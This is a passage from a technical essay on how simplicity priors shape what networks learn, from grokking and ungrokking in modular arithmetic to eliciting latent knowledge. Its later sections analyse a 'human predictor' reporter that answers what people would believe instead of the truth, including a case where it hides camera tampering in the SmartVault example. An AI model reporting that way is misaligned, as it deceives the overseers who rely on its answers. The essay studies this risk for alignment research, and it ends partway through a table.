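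Several measurements support this account. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues reduced the loss by 70% by deleting everything from the outputs except the components at the five frequencies. When they removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the neurons affect the answer, the network did worse than guessing.

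They also used the five frequencies to follow the rule through training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised without using them. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circuit for the rule, but its loss on the test pairs stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. So both programs were present in one network for thousands of epochs, and nobody could have detected the rule from test accuracy.

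### Other networks, same sums

Not every network solves the task in exactly this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that one-layer transformers use between three and eight frequencies, whereas one-layer MLPs use about half as many as the modulus (56 for a modulus of 113). Zhong and colleagues (2023), who named the algorithm the Clock, got qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that some models without attention don't use the trigonometric identities at all. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the identities in an image generator trained on a version of the task with pictures.

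These differences matter little to the question of whether a network memorises or generalises, because any variant that gets all 12,769 sums right is an acceptable implementation of the intended program. They do matter for claims about how simple the learned program is. For example, earlier analyses of networks trained on modular multiplication found all frequencies in use, which made the algorithm look much more complicated than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' use of the Fourier transform suited to addition.

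The network turns multiplication into addition by replacing each number with an exponent. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Under the transform that matches these exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies. Both analyses describe the same weights using different transforms.

### What the table costs and what the rule costs

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use weight norm to explain why the network gives up a table that already gets every training pair right. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the training loss keeps falling as the right answer's logit rises further above the others. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit (a mechanism inside the network) efficient if it produces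 large logits from small weights. If the rule is more efficient than the table, training can reduce the total penalty by strengthening the rule and weakening the table, even though both give the same answers on the training pairs.

Grokking also requires the rule to be slower to learn than memorisation. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The first table was right everywhere, and the second was right only on the training set. When the first table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. Test loss never fell when the first table was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables were equally fast to learn.

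The rule circuit already gives the right answer for a new training pair, so it needs no extra weight as the training set grows. The table circuit has to change for nearly every new pair, so it needs more weight to reach the same logits. The table should therefore be more efficient with a handful of examples, until the training set reaches a critical size beyond which the rule should be more efficient. This critical dataset size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because weight decay penalises both circuits equally for a given weight norm.

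Varma and colleagues measured how large a network's weights must be to produce a given logit by memorising alone or by using the rule alone. For memorising, they trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing to learn except a table. For the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and selected those in which the trigonometric algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the weights needed by the others didn't depend on its size. However, the size of the weights varied a lot with the random starting point, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some that used the rule.

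### Taking data away

The theory also predicts that a network that has already learned the rule should return to memorising if it is trained further on fewer pairs than the critical number. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed at 100%. Changing the strength of weight decay made little difference, as predicted. They also found ungrokking on many of their other arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

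In Bayesian terms, the rule still fitted every remaining example, but the table had become simple enough for the prior to favour it. A network that has learned the intended program can therefore lose it through further training on correctly labelled data.

Near the critical size, the theory also allows, but does not require, the two circuits to end up sharing the network. In 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with test accuracy stuck at an intermediate level, and many others stayed at one for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

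However, the critical size depends on the network's state when training starts. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached a test accuracy of 70%, but networks that had already learned the rule kept about the same accuracy when trained further on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits the network learns.

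If the crossover is at 900 pairs and the table needs 6.8 bits per pair, the rule is as complex for the network as a table of about 6,100 bits. Writing the rule in an ordinary programming language takes perhaps a hundred bits. The conversion is rough because weight norm isn't measured in bits, but a gap this large makes it risky to estimate a network's prior from the length of source code.

The main weakness of the theory is its reliance on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation, but others have observed grokking with no weight decay at all. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect, which would make their explanation incomplete rather than wrong. They also note that the transition is sharp only if there are no circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency between the table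 and the rule. A language model relies on many circuits that vary widely in both, so we shouldn't expect such a sharp transition there.

### How weight decay moves the network

More recent theory describes the path from the table to the rule. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) begins with a two-weight model that predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so any weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches about (0, 2) within ten steps. The model now doubles the second number, so it would give 10 for 3 + 5. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line of perfect solutions to the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1), where the model adds its two inputs.

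Musat proves that something similar holds for larger networks, assuming a smooth network, squared error, very small training steps and a vanishingly small weight decay. Once the weights reach the set of perfect solutions, they stay close to it. Near this set the loss gradient points straight towards it, so the loss keeps the weights near the set but doesn't push them along it. Weight decay alone moves them along the set, in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates matched this direction best during the grokking stage. Musat reports that Boursier and colleagues (2026) independently proved a very similar result, in which the network fits the data in a fast phase and its norm shrinks in a slow one.

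Minimising the norm helps only if the intended program has a small norm. In the two-weight example, if the intended rule had been "double the second number", the network would have found it in the first ten steps, and weight decay would then have moved the network away from it. The minimisation may also stop at a local minimum, where the norm is larger than the smallest norm that the theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* is about.

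### A Bayesian formula for the same trade-off

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, describes a related trade-off without reference to weight decay. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare two regions of weight space, each centred on a different solution. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior weight, so the region with the lower free energy is the more probable. For a large number of examples n it is approximately

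$$F_n \;\approx\; n\,\ell+\lambda\log n$$

Here ℓ is the average loss per example at the solution, and the logarithm is natural. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the region of nearly equally good weights shrinks as one becomes stricter about "nearly". Up to logarithmic factors,

$$\text{volume of nearby weights with excess loss below }\epsilon\;\propto\;\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

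Suppose the loss grows with the square of a single weight's distance from its best value. The range of acceptable values is then proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Each further such weight adds another ½, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. If the loss instead grows with the fourth power of the distance, the range is proportional to the fourth root of ε and the weight adds only ¼. A small λ therefore means a broad basin, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat as the mark of a simple solution.

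The second term of the formula follows from this. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n. This penalty on complex programs grows with the data, although much more slowly than the loss term, whereas the penalty from a description-length prior is fixed.

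For example, suppose the simpler of two solutions has λ = 10 and the more complex one has λ = 50, but the simpler one has 0.01 more loss per example. The simpler solution has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 40 log n, which holds until n is about 42,600. At 10,000 examples, the simpler solution's extra loss adds 100 to its free energy, while the other's extra complexity adds 368. At 100,000 examples the figures are 1,000 and 461, so the more complex solution has a much lower free energy. If the two had equal loss, the simpler one would have the lower free energy for any amount of data.

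The formula doesn't apply directly to the table in modular addition, because the table grows with the training set and λ is a property of a fixed solution. It also doesn't describe SGD, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one case where training behaved much as the formula would suggest. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the input. The networks first approached a solution that generalises, with a low estimated λ, and then settled on one that memorises, with a higher λ. Grokking happens in the opposite order, so it can't be a general law both that networks learn simple solutions first and that they memorise first.

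### Why the shortest program may lose

λ is less closely tied to program length than it seems. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. If it has a small chance of misreading each symbol of the program, those probabilities can serve as adjustable weights, all equal to zero for the error-free program. A symbol that matters usually adds ½ to λ. But if the program still gives the right output after up to s misreadings of that symbol, small error rates affect the output less, so the basin is flatter and the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2).

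A program of 100 ordinary symbols then has λ = 50, if the contributions simply add up. A longer program could run the same code three times and take a majority vote, so that one misreading no longer matters. If the voting takes 20 more symbols at ½ each, it adds 10, and the original 100 symbols now contribute at most 100/3, for a total of at most about 43. The posterior would favour the longer program although both give the same outputs. A speed prior might well reverse this, because the longer program takes three times as long to run.

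Nobody knows whether training real networks favours redundancy in this way. But the example shows that one can't determine the Bayesian preference by counting symbols, even when the prior over weights has no explicit term for robustness.

### Shortcuts and the right amount of data

So far the rule has been both simpler and more accurate than memorisation. The worked example with λ shows what can happen when the intended program is the more complex one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on thousands of pages of specifications, which together make one correct way to behave the unique minimum of the loss. A cruder policy that complies in most cases may have a much smaller λ. With limited data, the posterior can favour that policy even though the specifications contain no mistakes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect methods that compress a trained model,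 such as pruning, to make the problem worse, since these also sacrifice some accuracy for simplicity.

This is a proof of concept, and they don't measure λ for any such policy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, test a similar idea on actual networks. In their version, a learner picks the program p that minimises

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where L(p) is the program's length in bits, N the number of examples, and D(p) the average number of bits per example that it wastes compared with the best possible predictor. They consider three candidates: a shortcut, a robust program that uses only the features that determine the label, and a more complex program that also picks up on clues to where each example came from.

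As a made-up example, suppose the shortcut, robust and complex programs are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 bits long and waste 0.1, 0.01 and 0 bits per example. The robust program overtakes the shortcut at 900/0.09 = 10,000 examples. The complex program is 9,000 bits longer than the robust one and saves 0.01 bits per example, as in the earlier example, so it catches up at 900,000. Between 10,000 and 900,000 examples, the learner uses the robust program. Outside that range, it relies on features that may fail in a new setting. Too much data can therefore be as harmful as too little if something irrelevant improves predictions on the training distribution.

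Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark also predicted the label to some extent. The watermark came from a bank of patterns that differed between environments. To estimate the length of the program that uses each feature, they trained a network on data in which only that feature was informative and added up the excess loss until the network had learned it. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it.

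The predicted dataset sizes at which the network would switch features agreed well with the observed ones (correlation 0.976). Making colour less reliable caused the network to switch from colour to shape with less data, and adding more watermark patterns meant it needed more data to switch from shape to watermarks. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only programs that use one type of feature.

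The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the lengths come from training networks on the same features. In effect, Marty and colleagues use how quickly a network learns each of three features separately to predict how it will treat them together. The prediction could have failed, but its success is little evidence about program length in any ordinary programming language.

Marty and colleagues' framework also suggests that pretraining might help by reducing the number of bits needed to specify the intended program. A pretrained model already contains a lot of structure learned from other data, so a complex but robust program may need few additional bits, just as the delivery program needed few bits to name the next street once it had the street map. They did not test this explanation in these experiments.

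## Honest answers against predictions of what people would say

Researchers could check all 12,769 sums in the modular addition task, but nobody can check every answer a network might give to questions about the world. In a case Christiano described in 2021, a network receives video of the last few days and answers questions in ordinary language about what happens next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" People who know what happened afterwards write the training answers.

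Suppose someone is about to blackmail Alice and the network's world model is good enough to predict it. If we ask about Alice, we want to hear about the blackmail. A network that predicts what people would say will leave it out whenever the people who write the answers wouldn't have noticed it.

### One world model, two last steps

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) describes the honest translator and the human predictor as programs that share a world model and a procedure for deducing further statements from it, and differ only in the head.

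The honest translator's head translates the question into the world model's internal language, finds the answer there, and translates it back into English. The human predictor's head looks for a statement of the form "the person answers A to question q about video x" and outputs A. It handles the question as a string of characters, so it doesn't need to connect the word "train" to trains.

In Christiano's illustration, the honest translator takes N + 10,000 bits to specify and the human predictor takes N + 1,000, where N is the trillion bits of the world model. The translator is longer because its head has to specify how words relate to the contents of the world model, and the meanings of words contain a lot of irregular detail that doesn't compress well. The human predictor's head can leave this detail out, because a world model that predicts people well must already contain whatever makes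 them talk as they do. The head only has to point to the place where the world model represents what goes into the training set. In a sense, the honest program encodes language twice, once in its model of people and once in its head.

The argument doesn't depend much on the exact figures, but it does require the world model to include people in some detail. That is a natural assumption here, since the questions are about Alice. A network that had modelled only bouncing spheres would have no model of people for a human predictor to use, so the predictor would have to include its own.

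### Reusing the language in the human model

If the world model already contains language, the honest translator may be able to use it too, just as the delivery program's routine used the street map. Suppose the honest head can take r of its 10,000 bits from the model of people, and needs p bits to locate them and connect them to the rest. It is then at least as cheap as the human predictor if

$$10{,}000-r+p\;\le\;1{,}000$$

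With r = 9,500 and p = 500, for example, the two programs are equally complex. Hubinger finds it very plausible that reuse closes the gap in this way. But he expects it only to remove the human predictor's advantage, so some other factor would still have to favour the honest program.

Reuse requires the world model to represent the meanings of words in a form that a short routine can read. Hubinger describes two cases where this fails. In the first, the world model represents people at the level of neurons, so their knowledge of English is spread over the connections of a simulated brain and is hard to extract. The human predictor doesn't need to extract it, because it can run the simulation and output the simulated person's answer.

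In the second case, the world model does contain an explicit procedure for turning facts into words, but the procedure includes people's errors. For example, it might include the rule that people say "the diamond is in the room" whenever the camera shows a diamond. A head that copies the procedure also copies this rule, so it answers just like the human predictor. Removing the errors would take extra bits and would not improve the fit to a training set in which people made no errors.

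The second case seems more worrying. Simulating neurons is a needlessly detailed way to predict what someone will say, so a network with limited computation would probably use a coarser model. But a model that predicts people well has to include their mistakes. Hubinger doesn't try to settle how likely either case is, and assumes for the rest of the essay that an ordinary simplicity prior isn't enough.

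A commenter on the essay raised a different difficulty. A question like "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many true answers, and choosing among them requires knowing what the person asking cares about, so an honest answerer might also need something close to a prediction of that person. Hubinger replied that the training set could consist of narrower questions with one right answer, and that a network that had learned the honest translator from these might generalise to the rest. The comparison of complexity is therefore clearest for questions of fact, such as how many chairs are in a room.

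### When the labels contain mistakes

Even a prior that favours the honest translator can lose to mistaken labels. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and people get a fraction ε of them wrong. An honest program that treats the errors as random can't predict which labels are wrong, and on each example it loses on average

$$H(\epsilon)=-\epsilon\log_2\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

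bits compared with a program that foresees every error. If one label in 200 is wrong, this is about 0.045 bits. Suppose that someone changed the prior so that the honest translator was 9,000 bits cheaper than the human predictor. The human predictor would still catch up after about 200,000 examples, only about 1,000 of them with wrong labels. Collecting more labels of the same quality would then increase its lead.

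This calculation assumes that the human predictor can predict the errors. If people make random errors, both programs lose the same 0.045 bits and the comparison doesn't change. Christiano gives the example of someone who glances into a room, counts the chairs, and misses one hidden behind something. If the network can't detect the chair, or can't predict that the person would miss it, the wrong label doesn't help the human predictor.

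Christiano therefore aims for labels with no mistakes that the network itself could identify, which is less demanding than perfect labels. One of his suggestions is to show people pairs of the network's answers and train only on the pairs where they are confident that one answer is better. Training then penalizes an honest answer only when people are confidently wrong about it. He has no finished method for making the data good enough, though he is fairly optimistic about finding one.

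### A penalty on complexity

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mostly set aside mistaken labels and ask whether a penalty could make training prefer the honest translator when both programs fit the data perfectly. They imagine the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. A network called the predictor takes a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. Some sequences might tamper with the camera, so the diamond may not be safe even if the predicted video shows it in place. The designers therefore add a second head, the reporter, and train it to answer questions about situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

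The report is organized as a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a conceivable case where it would fail. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but may give little evidence of how often it would.

In the main test case, the predictor and people each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities linking them. The two nets have different variables. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The honest translator computes the person's variable by searching the predictor's points for the diamond. The human predictor takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

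The complexity comparison differs from the one in Christiano's earlier argument because here the predictor need not contain a model of people. The human predictor must then specify the person's entire Bayes net and a way of reasoning with it, while the honest translator only needs to define the person's concepts in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the honest translator. The designers could strengthen this effect by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, since each honest reporter would then need only a few definitions.

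The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human predictor's length depends on the person's Bayes net, which stays the same size, but the honest translator's length can grow with the predictor's, and the report finds no obvious upper limit. Suppose the predictor models the world as physical fields and someone asks how many people are in the room. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and finally people, and each layer adds to its length. Christiano and his co-authors concede that this example isn't realistic. But if translation took even 0.1% as many bits as a trillion-bit world model, that would be a billion bits, 100,000 times Christiano's earlier figure.

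Even if the honest translator builds on what the predictor has already worked out, it may not be simpler than a program that predicts what people would say. Doing without a model of people shortens the translator by at most the length of that model, which is a constant. If the predictor is large enough, translation can add more length than that.

The length of the human predictor may not be constant, because people may have AI assistants when they judge the answers, and the predictor would then have to model people who understand much more. Giving the assistants more computing power would also lengthen the predictor. However, there is probably an upper limit to the complexity of the best account of the world that people could reach by doing science. The assistants may also share most of their weights with the predictor, in which case modelling them would add little to its length.

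### A penalty on computation time

The human predictor has to reason through the person's Bayes net to answer even a simple question, whereas the honest translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. Christiano and his co-authors therefore consider penalising or limiting the reporter's computation. A large predictor is a problem here too, because with 10^13 variables the translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question, which is slow even if each lookup is quick.

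But the human predictor's running time can also grow with the available computing power. Most real inference problems are too hard to solve exactly, so a program that approximates the answer can always use more time to improve its guess. The honest translator avoids all of that work by reusing the predictor's own inference, so it saves more time as computers get larger, whereas a saving in description length does not grow for this reason.

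The figures in this table are made up to show the difference. "Easy" means the human predictor can finish its reasoning exactly, and "hard" means it uses whatever time is available.

| Variables in the predictor | Honest translator, bits | Human predictor, bits | Honest translator, steps | Human predictor, steps (easy) | Human predictor, steps (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^4 | 10^7 | 10^5 | 10^7 | 10^7 |
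| 10^9 | 10^6 | 10^7 | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^10 |
| 10^12 | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^11 | 10^7 | 10^13 |

With these figures, the complexity penalty favours the honest translator at the two smaller predictor sizes but favours the human predictor at the largest. The time penalty favours the honest translator at every size if inference is hard, but only at the smallest size if inference is easy.

The counterexample to the time penalty is a training set on which inference is easy. The human predictor may not need to solve the world's hard inference problems, such as reading an encrypted message, to match the training labels, because people can't solve them either. The honest translator might also be unable to read the message, so the example wouldn't distinguish the two. To make the penalty work, the designers would need training questions that require difficult inference from the human predictor but that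 the honest translator can answer with little computation. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such a dataset exists, and find this counterexample much less discouraging than the previous ones.

A related approach penalizes the reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. If a robber steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later rips, the honest translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human predictor can answer only after the predictor has worked out whether the camera will show the rip. But suppose a skilled robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then work out early that people will believe the diamond is safe, and only later whether it is. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond is safe or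 that people will think so answers sooner than the honest translator.

The designers could also compare the reporter's answers across many inputs. If two situations are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, a human predictor reports tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious to someone who sees both answers. To avoid this, it would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible inputs, which might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists and may sometimes take little computation to find, but they describe their argument for this as far from conclusive.

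### When the world model uses different concepts

The large predictor is an example of an ontology mismatch, in which the network's world model divides up the world differently from ours. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a network that makes long-range predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without representing what any individual believes or wants. They consider clean differences like these less likely than messy ones, where much of what happens inside the network doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

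To compare the two programs in this case, let ω be the observations, such as a video. The network's world model gives probabilities P′ to states s′ of the world, and a person's world model gives probabilities P to states s. A map c converts the network's states into the person's. The answers to a question q are then

$$\text{honest translator:}\quad \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\;c(P'(s'\mid\omega))\big)$$

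$$\text{human predictor:}\quad \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid\omega)\big)$$

The honest translator reasons in the network's world model and converts the result with a map c. The human predictor uses the network's world model to generate a video ω, then reasons about it in the person's world model. If a world with the diamond and a world without it produce the same video, c still distinguishes them, but the human predictor cannot because it reasons only from the video.

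Apart from the parts they share, the honest translator has to specify c and the human predictor has to specify P. People may have arrived at their world model through something like a search for a simple model that predicts what they see, which would make P short, but nothing similar keeps c short. The human predictor could therefore be the simpler program even for a network that had no other use for a model of people. Christiano has doubts about this argument, partly because c and the network's world model together already determine most of P. If that made P short to specify once c was given, specifying c might save at least as much description length as it adds.

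Honest answers in this sense also leave things out, because c drops whatever the person has no concept for. If the network models bacteria and the person doesn't, c keeps only the fact that Alice is ill. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but later thought it probably wasn't. His main reason is that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand, and an honest translator could report those consequences.

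### Learning the translator in small steps

Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest used the fact that a large predictor develops from smaller ones during training. The designers train a series of reporters for more and more capable predictors, rather than one for the final predictor, and penalise only the complexity of each change from one reporter to the next. For a simple predictor, the honest translator may well be the simplest reporter. Suppose that each later update to it takes 200 bits, while switching to a human predictor takes 1,000 at any stage. After 50 updates, the changes to the honest translator total 10,000 bits, but each one took fewer bits than switching would have. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that in ordinary training, a network that is honest early on will stay honest because small changes are enough to keep it so.

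The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of representing the world. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off by a fixed rule, and some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. A predictor that has tracked only individual cells could start tracking gliders too, giving the new method a weight of 0.1% in its predictions. The predictions hardly change, but an honest reporter now needs a complete translation for gliders. If that translation takes 5,000 bits and a model of what people would say takes 1,000, using the model for the new method adds fewer bits. As the new method gains weight, the reporter would gradually become dishonest, and at no step would switching appear to take more bits than staying honest.

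This idea won a prize for overcoming the counterexamples known at the time, but the organisers had a further counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. They also received proposals to train on judgments from increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly trains a language model on examples that vary in the quality of oversight, then asks it at deployment for the answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The organisers objected to such schemes because the simplest program may be one that predicts the labelling process at each level of quality, and its output for a level absent from training could be almost anything.

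### What a proof can rule out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to state the problem. These are graphs of random variables with arrows from causes to effects, in which some variables are an agent's decisions and one is the utility that training rewards. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it directly, in which case their feedback can't depend on it directly either.

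An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world, M^A, given what the agent observes:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y\mid \text{observations})\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid \text{observations})\quad\text{for all }\hat y$$

A football referee whose linesmen are 99% accurate will sometimes make an honest call that is false. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to determine the right answer. Rewarding true answers may therefore train honesty, but two further theorems show where this can fail. Both concern robustly capable agents, which earn the highest possible reward under every relevant change in the environment.

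In the first theorem, the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn to predict them. Every robustly capable agent then gives the answers that the evaluator would believe. This is the limiting case of the argument about mistaken labels, in which the agent has learned everything that affects its reward. Random mistakes need not have the same effect.

The second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, a software engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss subtle bugs in adversarial ones. If the training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce an agent that predicts the engineer's verdicts instead of one that answers honestly.

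This result is weaker than the title suggests. The theorem shows that training may produce the wrong agent, but not how likely that is, and it depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Likewise, no amount of data from the original six inputs could distinguish "copy a" from the majority vote. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so their framework has no map c and no penalty for translation.

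A simplicity prior, a time penalty or the two-headed prior that Christiano proposed would each make training more likely to produce some agents that fit the data than others. The second theorem assumes indifference among those agents, so it doesn't apply to these methods and can't show that the search for a better prior is hopeless. The first theorem doesn't make that assumption, so it is harder to avoid.

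## A prior built to make honest answers as cheap as imitation

Christiano's 2021 proposal is meant to remove the 9,000 extra bits that the honest translator needs by changing the order in which the prior specifies the parts of a network. The prior would first specify language, which the honest program otherwise has to encode twice. Most of the people a world model could contain don't use language correctly, so a network that already has the language needs fewer bits to pick out the ones who do.

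### Drawing the network in two stages

The network in the proposal has one world model and two heads, so it gives two answers to every question. The designers hope that one head will translate honestly while the other predicts what a person would say. They collect questions that they believe people answered correctly, so the two heads should agree on all of them. The prior then treats the network as the result of a random procedure:

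1. Draw both heads and part of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions.
2. Draw the rest of the world model, including the people. If the heads disagree on any training question, discard this second draw and repeat it, keeping the first.

Training looks for the parameters that most probably produced the training answers under this procedure.

A small example shows why the repetition helps. Suppose the second stage fills an empty slot with one of 16 equally likely numbers, and fitting the data requires a 7. Program A is 3 bits long and accepts any number in the slot. Program B is 7 bits long because it includes a check that only a 7 passes. If we draw everything once, A with a 7 has a probability of 2^-3 × 1/16 = 2^-7, and B with a 7 has a probability of 2^-7 × 1/16 = 2^-11. If we repeat the second stage until the check passes, every draw of B ends with a 7. B's probability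 rises to 2^-7, the same as A's, because the repetition offsets the 4 bits that the check adds to B's length.

In general, for a first stage a, a second stage b, and the event G that the check passes, each combination that passes has the probability

$$P_{\text{two-stage}}(a,b)=\frac{P(a)\,P(b\mid a)}{P(G\mid a)}$$

The less likely a random second stage is to pass, the bigger the boost. The boost occurs only because the first stage stays the same during the repetition. If every failure restarted the whole procedure, A with a 7 would remain 16 times as likely as B with a 7.

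The result also depends on what each stage contains. A commenter on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* considered a case where the first stage completes the shared part of the network and the second fills in only the two heads. The heads then agree only if the procedure draws the same function twice, so a function with probability q gets a weight proportional to q². A 9,000-bit advantage for the human predictor would become 18,000 bits. Hubinger agreed that this can happen with some first stages, but the proposal relies on others, which fix both heads and leave the second stage to fill in the part of the world model that represents people.

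In theory, the same trick could work under a plain simplicity prior. A program could store only the first stage and the rule that the heads must agree, then work out the second stage each time it ran. But it would have to solve a very hard search problem before answering any question. Christiano moves the search into training, where it still takes a lot of computation but has to happen only once.

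### Where the 10,000 bits come from

Christiano's example has a world model of N bits (a trillion), an honest head of 10,000 bits and a predicting head of 1,000 bits. He puts half of the world model and both heads in the first stage, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage takes another N/2. Without the agreement condition, the total would be N + 11,000 bits, which is more than either the honest translator or the human predictor needs alone.

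If a fraction q of the possible second stages makes the heads agree, the condition saves log₂(1/q) bits. Christiano takes q to be 2^-10,000, which gives

$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2}+11{,}000\right)+\left(\tfrac{N}{2}-10{,}000\right)=N+1{,}000$$

The network with an honest head now costs exactly as much as the human predictor.

An honest head takes 10,000 bits to specify, so a random draw from the simplicity prior produces one with probability 2^-10,000. The value of q rests on Christiano's assumption that a randomly drawn model of people is no more likely than that to produce people who use language correctly. A commenter thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference in length between the two heads. Christiano replied that the predicting head's 1,000 bits only locate what a person says and don't affect how often a random person would say the right thing.

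The assumption could well be false. Language evolved, so a world model that starts from simple physical laws and runs long enough might produce competent speakers much more often than random draws of a head would. If a random model of people used language correctly with probability 2^-6,000, the condition would save only 6,000 bits, and the honest network would need N + 5,000 bits. Christiano expects such cases to be harmless when the method is combined with iterated amplification, in which copies of a model help people evaluate its answers, but he doesn't give the argument.

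The training set also has to be large and varied. On 50 yes-or-no questions, a randomly drawn model of people that guesses will match the honest head on every question about once in 2^50 draws, so the condition saves only about 50 bits. Saving 10,000 bits this way would take at least 10,000 correctly answered questions of this kind.

The method can make the honest program need as few bits as the imitating one, but not fewer. The second stage can produce agreement by building the honest head's translation into the model of people, so that the modeled people answer exactly as the honest head does. This takes about 10,000 bits at most. The probability of agreement therefore can't be much below 2^-10,000, and conditioning on agreement can't save many more bits than it took to specify the honest head.

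### Two sets of labels

If the prior favours neither program, the choice between them has to depend on something else. Christiano's second step uses two ways of labelling. In the simple one, a person who is present answers the question. The careful one uses camera footage, the answers of many people, traces from computer programs and perhaps help from machine learning systems. It can also label hypothetical situations produced by a generative model.

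The small dataset contains only questions on which both labels are identical and the designers trust them. The large dataset contains the small one plus perhaps a tenth as many cases where the careful process catches a mistake in the simple label. The heads must agree on the small dataset, and the first head must answer correctly on the large one.

One could use the two datasets without changing the prior, by training on the small one, testing on the caught mistakes, and restarting from scratch after every failure. That would be hopelessly slow, and it would probably still produce the wrong program, because a network can pass the test by predicting the careful labels. Christiano puts the length of a head that does this at 2,000 bits, which is 8,000 fewer than an honest head, so a plain simplicity prior would make such a network 2^8,000 times as likely as one with an honest head.

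Under the two-stage prior, each head can be honest, predict the simple labels ("simple"), or predict the careful ones ("careful"), so there are nine possible pairs. The designers will use the first head's answers, so they want that head to be honest.

| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total | Fits the large dataset | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
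| honest | simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 | yes | the small dataset fixes correct language use |
| honest | careful | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 | yes | careful labels are harder to predict than simple ones |
| honest | honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 | yes | a second copy of a head is free |
| careful | honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 | yes | careful labels are harder to predict even for a network that has the honest head |
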